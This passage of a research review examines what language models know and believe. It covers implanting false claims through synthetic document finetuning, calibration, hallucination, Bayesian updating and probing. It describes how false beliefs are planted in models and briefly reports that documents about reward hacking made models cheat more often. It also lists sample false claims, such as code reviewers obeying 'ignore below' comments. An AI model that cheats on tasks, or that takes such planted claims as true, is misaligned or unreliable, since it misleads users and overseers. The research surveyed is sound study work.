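Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or making up extra ones. Larger models trained on enough diaries did much better, and did as well on diaries with many entries as on those with few. Every model improved when Prato and colleagues put all of a person's entries into a single document. The difference was greatest for Google's Flan-T5 models, which were nearly perfect with single documents but did badly with scattered entries unless both the model and the dataset were large.

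Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know, which goes a little further than the evidence. A model that has written out Tom's third entry, and has nothing stored for a fourth, can stop there even if it had not represented the total beforehand. A better test would be to ask the model how many entries Tom wrote without letting it list them first.

### Implanting false claims

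True facts make integration hard to measure because a model may have learned them from many sources. False claims avoid this problem, since the model's original training text mostly contradicts them or doesn't mention them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used false claims in *Believe It or Not* to measure what they call belief depth. They count a claim as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents things it learned in its original training. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time in most tests, and sorted them by how plausible they were initially.

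| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | The Berlin Wall was a fabrication by Western intelligence. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days. |

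The last group needs careful interpretation. One of the "false" claims listed for it in the appendix is that attackers killed or injured Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened. Claims about events after the cutoff are also easy to implant, because the model's original training data contains nothing that contradicts them.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was a prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly to replace one stored association with another, such as 350 °F with 450 °F as the best temperature for baking a cake. The third was synthetic document finetuning. They described a world in which the claim was true, had a language model generate 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook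 passages, and trained the target model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim took about 20 million tokens of documents, which cost about $80 to produce.

The unedited model they call "base" was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Their results are therefore about assistants, and extending them to base models takes a further argument.

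### A cake at 450 °F

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (about 232 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (177 °C). A model that had only memorised the number could give it when asked for a baking temperature, so Slocum and colleagues also tested the model on tasks that depend on the claim less directly. They had it write code for a smart oven and create a web page with a recipe, and they asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked roughly how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since ovens that run hotter may not last as long. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

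On these tests, direct editing mostly failed. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both worked well, though less well for egregious claims in practical tasks. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

In one published example, Slocum and colleagues tested a subtle invented claim that traders unconsciously prefer prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. They asked models to estimate the tuition fees earned by graduate programmes combining psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The model trained on documents used the invented research to explain demand for the programmes, and estimated about $66 million. The prompted and directly edited models both estimated about $23 million. The example includes only one response from each model, and the estimates differ in many assumptions, so the claim may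 not explain the whole difference.

It is also unclear how much the models inferred. The description on which the documents were based includes some of the claim's implications, so the documents may have stated a few of the "indirect" answers outright. In the Fibonacci example, the model mostly repeated details from that description, including the name of an invented hedge fund. This still counts on the integration reading, because the information is available when it is relevant, but it is weaker evidence that the model can draw new conclusions from what it has learned.

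*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a response to earlier experiments with synthetic documents, argues that putting a false claim in the prompt doesn't make a model believe it in any sense that matters, so if a prompted model does well on a test of belief, the result is a false positive. By that standard, the cake tests can't show belief on their own, because prompted models did well on them too. They are still useful for measuring integration, as long as nothing in the prompt states the claim.

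The two methods did differ when the models were challenged. In one test, the prompt warned the model that it had just learned something false and told it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Prompted models often went back to the truth. One that had been going along with the Kansas claim now said correctly that voters had rejected the amendment, while the model trained on documents still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In another test, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave in, while those trained on documents usually defended the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. The models trained on documents again held some of the egregious claims less firmly.

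More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims, including the cake one, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They let it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and told it to look for contradictions. In one response about cakes, it noted that 350 °F is common advice, considered both temperatures, and chose 450 °F. Across the six claims, it changed its position on the claim during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

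When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the models trained on documents often accepted it. But the unedited model accepted a search result supporting the false claim about as readily. Accepting the correction therefore doesn't show that the implanted claim was only shallowly learned, because these models tend to accept search results in general.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the network's internal activity. The probes mostly classed the implanted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. A stricter test, on a smaller model, looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. It found one for most claims, but not for any of those about events after the cutoff, nor for three of the five about earlier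 events. The differences it found don't necessarily show disbelief, because the generated documents used words like "surprising" unusually often and the probe may have picked up on that.

### Gravity in problems and in criticism

Real gravity weakens with the square of distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Another of the egregious claims says that Newton discovered an inverse-cube law instead:

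F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r³

Under an inverse-cube law, gravity would be an eighth as strong at twice the distance. After training on documents that stated this false law, the model used it to solve physics problems. The law even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text containing the law, it identified the law as false.

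A model that had lost the true law couldn't have done this, so this model apparently had information supporting both laws, and the task determined which one it used. On the integration reading, this is a clear case of confusion, like giving a bridge's weight limit as three tonnes in a quiz and thirty in a driver's handbook. The model also fails Schwitzgebel's test for belief*, which requires that a model rarely deny the claim it is said to believe*.

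The difference between the two results probably has more to do with how much else depends on each claim than with the wording of the prompt. A Kansas referendum could have a different result without affecting much outside the state's politics, but an inverse-cube law of gravity would make planetary orbits unstable, so that a small disturbance could send the Earth into the Sun or away from it. Such a law conflicts with almost everything the model had read about the solar system, and 40,000 documents are unlikely to replace all of that. The prompt may still be part of the explanation. In one version, the model was told that the text came from another model with false beliefs, which makes a strange law of gravity easy to identify as the error. But the model with the Kansas claim got the same hint and still didn't find the error.

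### What makes a claim go deep

Variety mattered more than repetition for making a claim widely usable. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. When all the documents paraphrased the same description, models answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that used the claim indirectly. This extends Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording lets a model state a fact when asked, by showing that varied kinds of document help it use the fact in other tasks.

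When a claim was implausible, the number of different documents also affected answers to direct questions. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment, which reviewers then obey. About 80% of answers to open questions fitted this claim after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with about 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

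The apparent credibility of the documents made hardly any difference. Training implanted the claims about equally well whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Even a notice at the top of every document that its purpose was to make language models believe something false had little effect, except on egregious claims. Training on such documents still implanted the claims even though the unedited model, when asked, could easily recognise the documents as false.

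Slocum and colleagues found one kind of warning that did work. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction at the top of a document was less effective, and didn't fully prevent the model from adopting the more plausible claims.

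Synthetic documents can also make a claim *too* widely available. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for ALS. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it brought up Relyvrio. Mixing in ordinary web pages or putting a special tag at the start of each synthetic document made this less common. A score for integration should therefore penalize using information where it is irrelevant, which the simple average for the Tarn Bridge doesn't do.

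Training a model on false facts may also do wider damage. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that, afterward, true statements were harder to tell from false ones using the model's internal activity.

### Well integrated and false

The cake claim is false, like the weight limit imagined for the Tarn Bridge. A model can integrate a false claim but can't know it, so integration indicates something closer to belief than to knowledge.

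The experiments on credibility show that, on most accounts of knowledge, a model can integrate a true claim well and still not know it. If a model absorbs a claim just as readily from documents with no credible source, and even from documents labelled as false, then a well-integrated true claim may be true by luck.

Still, truth has some effect on how well a model integrates a claim. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the unedited model assigned to each false claim predicted much of the variation in how well the claim was integrated. Claims that fitted what the model had already learned were integrated more deeply. If most of the model's earlier training text was true, false claims will on average be harder to integrate. This protection is weakest for plausible errors about things that little else depends on, like a town's bridges or a referendum result.

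### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as something it already knew. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document. Then they gave it new claims, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that treats this as fact should mention the altitude when planning a trip to Canada's capital.

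A response counted as showing belief only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 claims, that is about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. The original model also often went along with a claim, but it nearly always attributed the claim to the prompt.

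With most kinds of claim, the model reasoned about consequences nearly as well as models trained on documents about that one claim, but it was more likely to give in when users told it that it was wrong. Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates a network's internal activity into words. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up often while the original model was processing a false claim, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true claims. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the scores again, but the researchers warn that it may have taught the model to hide the source without believing the claim any more firmly.

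None of this counts as integration of a training fact, because the information about Canada comes from the prompt. In training, the model learned a general habit of treating such claims as settled. But its answers can look just like those of a model that learned the claim from documents, so good test results are evidence of integration only if the tester knows what was in both the prompt and the training text.

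### Beliefs that the training text never states

A model can also pick up something like a belief from text that hardly ever states it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a theory used in cognitive behavioural therapy, that a basic belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to events, what they remember and how they explain things. They generated 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, for each of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. They trained separate versions of ten models, each version on the reactions for one belief.

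They then tested the models on situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log probability per token as the model's choice. The test included questions about coping, memory and the causes of events, topics that were absent from the training questions. Before training, models chose the reply for any given belief on these topics about 17% of the time on average, or one in six. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions had no such effect, and a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies explained only part of the increase.

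The results on factual questions matter most for deciding what a model knows. When they had to give an answer, versions trained to sound incapable got about as many questions right as versions trained to sound capable. But when "I don't know" was an option, the incapable-sounding versions chose it about three to six times as often as the others on questions that both could answer. They are a bit like Radford's student Jean, who gets the dates right while thinking that he is guessing. Testers who looked only at how often these versions answered would have concluded that they knew less.

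It is less clear that the models acquired a belief about themselves. Wu and colleagues also trained versions on the same sentences presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam. The judgements of these versions shifted too, though somewhat less. Within each version, judgements changed by similar amounts for the model itself, Sam and a third person who never appeared in training. The models may have learned what people in general are like, or how people in such texts tend to talk. The researchers use "belief" only for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

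Political views seem to spread less evenly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on liberal or conservative conversations had smaller effects on questions further from the training topics, although the effects still appeared on a test of gender bias. Descriptions of behaviour can also affect what a model does. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about whether Claude cheats to get high scores on tasks. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but they could make the models cheat more or less often, depending on their content. This is integration in a strong sense, because information about a subject changed behaviour and not only answers about that subject.

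### Carrying the results over to base models

The experiments on implanted claims and first-person reactions all used post-trained models, but some of the simpler findings come from base models or from the kind of training that produces them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, Chang and colleagues worked with Olmo during its original training, and Prato and colleagues started from base models in two of their three families. These studies support the view that a base model can store information without being able to use it widely, and that varied text and larger models help.

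The results on belief depth are harder to transfer to base models. Synthetic document finetuning uses the same next-token loss as a base model's original training, so there is no obvious reason why it should fail on a base model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on synthetic documents before the training that shapes an assistant's values, and found that the documents could change which values the models adopted from identical later training. Training before that stage can therefore have lasting effects, although these documents were about values and not facts like oven temperatures.

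Testing is the main difficulty. A tester can easily write the opening of a recipe or a bakery's safety manual and see which temperature a base model supplies. But asking a base model what it "actually believes" only adds more text for it to continue, and the next words could belong to a stubborn baker or to one who has just realised his mistake. If the model then switches to 350 °F, it may have doubted the claim, or it may have predicted that this speaker would back down. A fairer test would implant the cake claim in a base model and compare how it continues many texts by well-informed bakers, some facing objections and some not. It would also need a control model trained on the same documents with the usual temperature, so that the tester could see how often bakers in such texts change their minds anyway.

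## Behavioural tests of uncertainty and confusion

Most testers can't control what a model was trained on. They can only give it text and examine what it writes or the probabilities it assigns. Researchers have several ways of turning these outputs into a number for how uncertain a model is. A high number doesn't necessarily mean the model is confused, because uncertainty and confusion are different states and either can occur without the other.

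### Entropy over wordings and over meanings

The usual measure of uncertainty is predictive entropy. If p stands for the probability of each possible continuation or answer, then

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Suppose a model completes "The Emergency Banking Act became law in" with 1933 at a probability of 0.97 and with three other years at 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.24 bits. If the model gives each of the four years 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the most that four options allow. Testers can compute entropy without knowing the right answer because, unlike perplexity, it doesn't depend on which word actually came next. For the same reason, low entropy doesn't show that an answer is right. A model that gave 0.97 to 1935 and 0.01 to each of three other years would also have an entropy of about 0.24 bits.

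Entropy over exact wordings can overstate a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy of these wordings is about 1.57 bits, although the model names the same city every time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) solves this by grouping answers that imply each other and computing the entropy over the groups. The three wordings form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero.

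Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib may give the right protein variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over wordings and 50% for guessing. But the method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. When a model gave a launch date sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998, the method treated these as different answers.

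### Uncertainty that information can remove

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information would remove it and aleatoric if it wouldn't. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is the toss of a fair coin. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), no further context or training data would let a model predict the result correctly more than 50% of the time. But *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could do better than chance. Whether uncertainty can be removed therefore depends on what information is available.

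They propose measuring it by adding some context C to a prompt X and working out how far the entropy of the output Y falls on average:

removable uncertainty = H(Y | X) − average of H(Y | X, C)

Suppose a text begins "Mercury is", and a model gives equal probability to continuations about the metal, the planet and the Roman god. The entropy over these three subjects is 1.58 bits. If a page title such as "The Planets" raises the planet's probability to 0.98 and lowers the other two to 0.01 each, the entropy falls by about 1.42 bits, to 0.16.

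However, entropy can fall for different reasons. An obituary that states a stranger's birthday also removes a model's uncertainty about the date, but it does so by supplying a fact the model lacked. To find out whether a model lacked only the context, testers have to add text that identifies the kind of document without revealing the answer.

### Calibration in base models

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models could often predict which questions they would answer correctly. In one of their methods, a model classified its own proposed answer as true or false, and its confidence was the probability it gave to "True".

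In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are calibrated over meanings, without asking the models to assess their own answers. They put five worked examples before each question, sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, so 35 answers of "Paris" out of 50 would count as 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on both mathematics and trivia when they answered directly.

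Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the training loss. A model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its most probable answer in all such cases, and training should produce such a simple improvement. But the network can make this adjustment only if, before it writes the first word, it can work out how its answers will be distributed. This explains why calibration broke down when models reasoned in writing before answering mathematical questions. Base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the 50 answers.

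Good calibration shows that a base model's uncertainty is a fairly good guide to its chance of error, but not that the model knows much. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options, and is right a quarter of the time, is perfectly calibrated and may know nothing about the subject. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models answered directly, their accuracy did not correlate with their calibration error, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

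Post-training often makes calibration worse. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, the version tuned only on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences made its calibration much worse. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every stage of post-training harmed the calibration of Olmo 2. Confidence was measured by the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which may explain why even the first stage looked harmful. *SupportCal* (2026) also reports that, on medical exam questions, base models are generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions.

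Tan and colleagues used this difference to correct overconfident assistants, by having the base model supply the confidence for the assistant's answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to 3. On SQuAD, another set of questions, the gap fell only from 53 points to 30. A base model's confidence can therefore still be badly off, at least when it scores another model's answers.

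### Why base models make up birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a well-calibrated base model will state some falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true. To illustrate the problem, they asked an assistant, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

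Their argument compares writing true statements with the task of telling true statements from errors. Any base model can serve as a classifier for this task: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and an error otherwise. They test the classifier on a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

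Here the error rate is how often the model generates errors, |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The misclassification rate is high for people whose birthdays weren't in the training text, because the model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. If δ is also small, the model must make many errors.

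To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the animals a biologist has caught belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that her next catch is a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts an allowance for sample size from this minimum, about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

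The bound uses the once-mentioned facts to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. It doesn't show that the model gets the once-mentioned facts themselves wrong, and it would hold even if the model remembered every birthday it had read. Real models do worse than that because they often fail to retain rare facts, as the nanochat results showed.

The argument also depends on calibration. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, but it would predict text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider such errors inevitable only for base models. Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

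A model that makes up a stranger's birthday is ignorant of it, not confused about it. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its entropy is about 8.5 bits, but it has no pieces of information about the date that could be connected or could conflict. Other errors may involve confusion. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no statistical reason for base models to err on facts that appear repeatedly, such as the details of well-known books and articles. When a model gets such a fact wrong, there must be another cause, such as how it stored the information.

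### Does confidence follow the evidence?

Evidence for a claim should raise a rational person's confidence in it, evidence against should lower it, and irrelevant information should leave it unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two assistants, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, against these rules of Bayesian reasoning. They put different kinds of passage before a question and asked for an answer and a confidence. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on science questions:

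| Passage before the question | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| Correct evidence | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| Evidence altered to conflict with the correct evidence | 82.7% | 57.2% |
| Correct evidence plus some altered sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| Evidence for a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% |

GPT-3.5 followed the rule for supporting evidence but broke the one for irrelevant information, which lowered its confidence more than conflicting evidence did. Kim and colleagues say models are "confused by irrelevant evidence". But a passage above an exam question is usually there to help answer it, so a system trained on such pages has some reason to expect a connection. Passages from a completely different field did less harm.

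Another weakness of the test is that it measures confidence in whichever answer the model gives, and that answer can change. If conflicting evidence makes a model switch confidently from one answer to another, its average confidence may barely change, even though it has responded to the evidence as the rule requires.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the same two options before and after the evidence. It also uses base models. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, perhaps Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. Suppose a model first assigns Austen half the probability it assigns Shakespeare. The speaker then mentions a preference for social observers, and the model's probability for that remark is four times as high for an Austen fan as for a Shakespeare fan. By Bayes' theorem, the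 model should now assign Austen twice the probability it assigns Shakespeare.

The models mostly moved in the right direction, but not far enough. On a logarithmic scale, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model moved, on average, a little under half as far as it should have. In this example, that would leave the two authors about level. The correlation between the required and actual changes rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues didn't test larger models.

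These results suggest that larger base models combine information within a text more coherently. They don't show that the models have coherent beliefs about the world, because the example concerns what an imaginary speaker will say next. Some other tests suggest less coherence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes an earlier finding that language models violate the martingale property. This property requires a learner's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it will hold after the next piece of evidence.

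### Taking one thing for another

Conflation needs different tests, because a model that has merged two things may be certain about the result. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) collects human names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place, a mineral or a bacterium, and puts them in sentences where either meaning would fit. This tests whether a model can tell that a name belongs to a person, but not whether it has merged two people.

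*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) deals with conflicting sources. Its dataset contains biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom also have a second biography that contradicts the first. A similar dataset could test whether a model conflates two people who share a name. Researchers could train a model on documents about two invented chemists with the same name but different birthplaces, employers and prizes. If the model then gave one chemist's prize in a text clearly about the other, and a control model trained with different names for the two chemists didn't, the shared name would have caused the conflation.

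Models also make mistakes about which model they are. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists several kinds of "identity confusion", such as claiming another model's name, abilities or developer, or giving links to its documentation. A model that only gives the wrong name may just be producing a likely phrase, since chatbots' statements about themselves can end up in training text. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used prompts designed to cause identity mistakes and found rates from 0% to 82% across 16 models. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. Base models are harder to test because they have no settled identity to be wrong about.

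In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year language models treat as the present. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense. They took a model's implied current year to be the first year for which present and future forms were more likely than past forms. Across 13 base models, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. But when base models completed openings such as "Story: The year is", their answers were scattered. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, whose training data ran to the end of 2023, gave an average year of 2016, with only about 6% confidence in its answers. After the first stage of post-training, it gave 2023 every time.

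The base model's scattered answers don't show that it was confused about the date, since people write stories in and about many different years. Post-trained models gave better evidence of confusion. When the prompt specified a different current year, models stated that year for 94.6% of the 351 target years, but their verbs implied it for only 1.7%. A model told that it is 2040 may therefore say so and still write about 2030 as the future. The stated year conflicts with the year implied by the verbs, although the stated year comes from the prompt and not from training.

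### What single transcripts can show

Some well-known examples of confusion are single responses that a user happened to notice, like the vending-machine model's promise to turn up in a blazer. In another, OpenAI's o3 wrote "Many of you" while summarising a Reddit discussion, as if it were addressing the forum's members. Perhaps o3 had lost track of its reader, or perhaps the preceding forum text had made a phrase common on forums more likely, as it would for a base model.

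Like case reports in medicine, such examples show that something can happen and suggest explanations worth testing. They can't show how often it happens, because people share strange responses and ignore ordinary ones. They are also weak evidence for any particular cause, because for nearly any mistake a model makes, we can think of some kind of training text in which the same words would have been normal.

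Testers could compare the explanations by having o3 summarise the original forum discussion many times, and do the same with a version rewritten as meeting minutes. They would then ask o3 who would read the summary. If "Many of you" appeared only in summaries of the forum version, and o3 still named the right reader, the style of the source would be the better explanation.

### Is confusion poor integration?

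The integration reading treats confusion as unconnected or conflicting information. Three cases show how this differs from measuring confusion by entropy.

A base model that continues "She tossed a fair coin and it landed on" should give heads and tails equal probability. The entropy over the two outcomes is then 1 bit, the maximum, but the model isn't confused. It can also use the coin's fairness elsewhere, for example by having a character expect about 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it correctly counts as not confused under the integration reading.

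Post-trained models do worse at this kind of task and have lower entropy. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that a base Llama model chose random numbers much more evenly than its post-trained versions, which favoured 7. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction tuning made choices less even in all 15 pairs of models. A model tested in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) chose heads 85.4% of the time, an entropy of 0.60 bits. When told to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30%, it gave one of them more than two million times the probability of the other. A model that can describe a distribution but can't follow it is failing to use something it knows, and its low entropy doesn't reveal the failure.

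An open-ended prompt such as "Mercury is" also produces high entropy without confusion. If adding a page title is enough to settle the subject, and the model then writes accurately about the planet or the metal, it has kept the two apart and lacked context rather than integration. The integration reading handles this case correctly only if testers supply the context before they score the answer. Otherwise, they may mark a model down for writing about the metal when they meant the planet.

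Semantic entropy can also be low when a model is confused. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that was asked to divide a third by a half. The answer is two thirds, but the model treated "a third" as 3 and repeatedly got 6, with a semantic entropy of zero. In one attempt, it used 3 in the calculation and then wrote that a third is 1/3. On the integration reading, this is confusion, because the model had the right information but didn't use it.

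Confident errors like these are fairly common. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that models consistently answered correctly, then changed the text around them. Roughly 10% to 40% of the resulting wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Both base and post-trained models made such errors. However, one of the added texts describes a student called Bob who only needs to get half the answers right, so a base model that has Bob make a mistake may be predicting the text well. The other text, in which a child asks for help with a school project, gives less reason to expect a wrong answer.

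Cases where a model merges two people are harder for the integration reading to explain. A model that has merged two chemists may use the combined biography consistently in quizzes, obituaries and stories. It would then score very well at integrating each chemist's prize on the simple measure used for the Tarn Bridge, even though it also uses the prize in texts about the wrong chemist.

Testers would therefore need to measure both. Suppose the model mentions the first chemist's prize in 90% of suitable texts about her and 85% of similar texts about her namesake, while a control model that never read about the prize mentions it in 5% of each. The gain is 85 points where the prize belongs and 80 where it doesn't. Only the second figure shows the conflation, so a score counts this kind of confusion as poor integration only if it penalises misplaced information, as the Relyvrio example suggested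 it should.

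## Evidence from inside the network

A behavioural test can show that a base model gives the right weight limit for a bridge, but not what in the network produced the answer. Many philosophers think a system has a belief only if it has an inner state of the right kind. Researchers can look for such states far more easily in a network than in a brain, because they can record every number the network computes, change any of them, and run it again.

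### Belief as a state that stands for something

On Fodor's account, a belief is an inner state with the right content and effects. This is a form of representationalism. On such theories, Block's imaginary lookup machine has no beliefs about the rain, even if it talks sensibly about the weather, because it has no state that stands for the rain.

There are several theories of what makes an inner state represent something, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the main condition of each. Their central example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". It was trained only to predict the next move, so it is in effect a base model for Othello. The researchers did not give it the rules or a description of the board.

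Informational theories such as Dretske's hold that a state must carry information about what it represents. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

Fodor also requires that the state have effects. A probe that had learned the rules could have computed the board from a list of past moves in the network's activity, even if the network never represented the board. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activity so that the probe read a black square as white. The network then predicted moves that fit the altered board.

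Fodor's other requirement is that representations combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT did just as well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. But later work suggested that it chose moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. The evidence from larger models is more encouraging. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combined separately stored facts to answer a question. They also found that a concept activated the same internal features in English, French and Chinese. On the integration reading, this would count in the model's favour, because it means that information is available well beyond the sentences it came from.

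Structural theories require representations to be arranged like the things they stand for, as the marks on a map are. Researchers fitted a probe to the activity of Llama 2 models processing place names, and the positions it produced roughly matched the places' real locations.

According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever evolution, or some similar process, selected it to track. For example, toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and toads with this state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough to evolution, because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss.

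This last condition is the one base models are least certain to meet. Tracking the board is an excellent way to predict Othello moves, so it hardly matters whether training selected for tracking the board or for predicting moves. The difference matters with web text, because a state that tracks what flat-earth pamphlets say reduces the loss on those pamphlets, just as a state that tracks the shape of the Earth reduces the loss on geography books. Representing the world can be a means of predicting text, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue, but the theory alone doesn't show which internal states represent the world and which represent only what people write.

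### Dispositions to act

A belief has to guide action as well as represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on whether models meet the first condition inconclusive. They don't think it matters much that a model only produces text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also point to experiments with economic games. In one game, a player proposes how to split some money, and another accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 made more generous offers after it had played the player who accepts or rejects them. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they break a goal into parts, run tests, and revise their plans when something fails.

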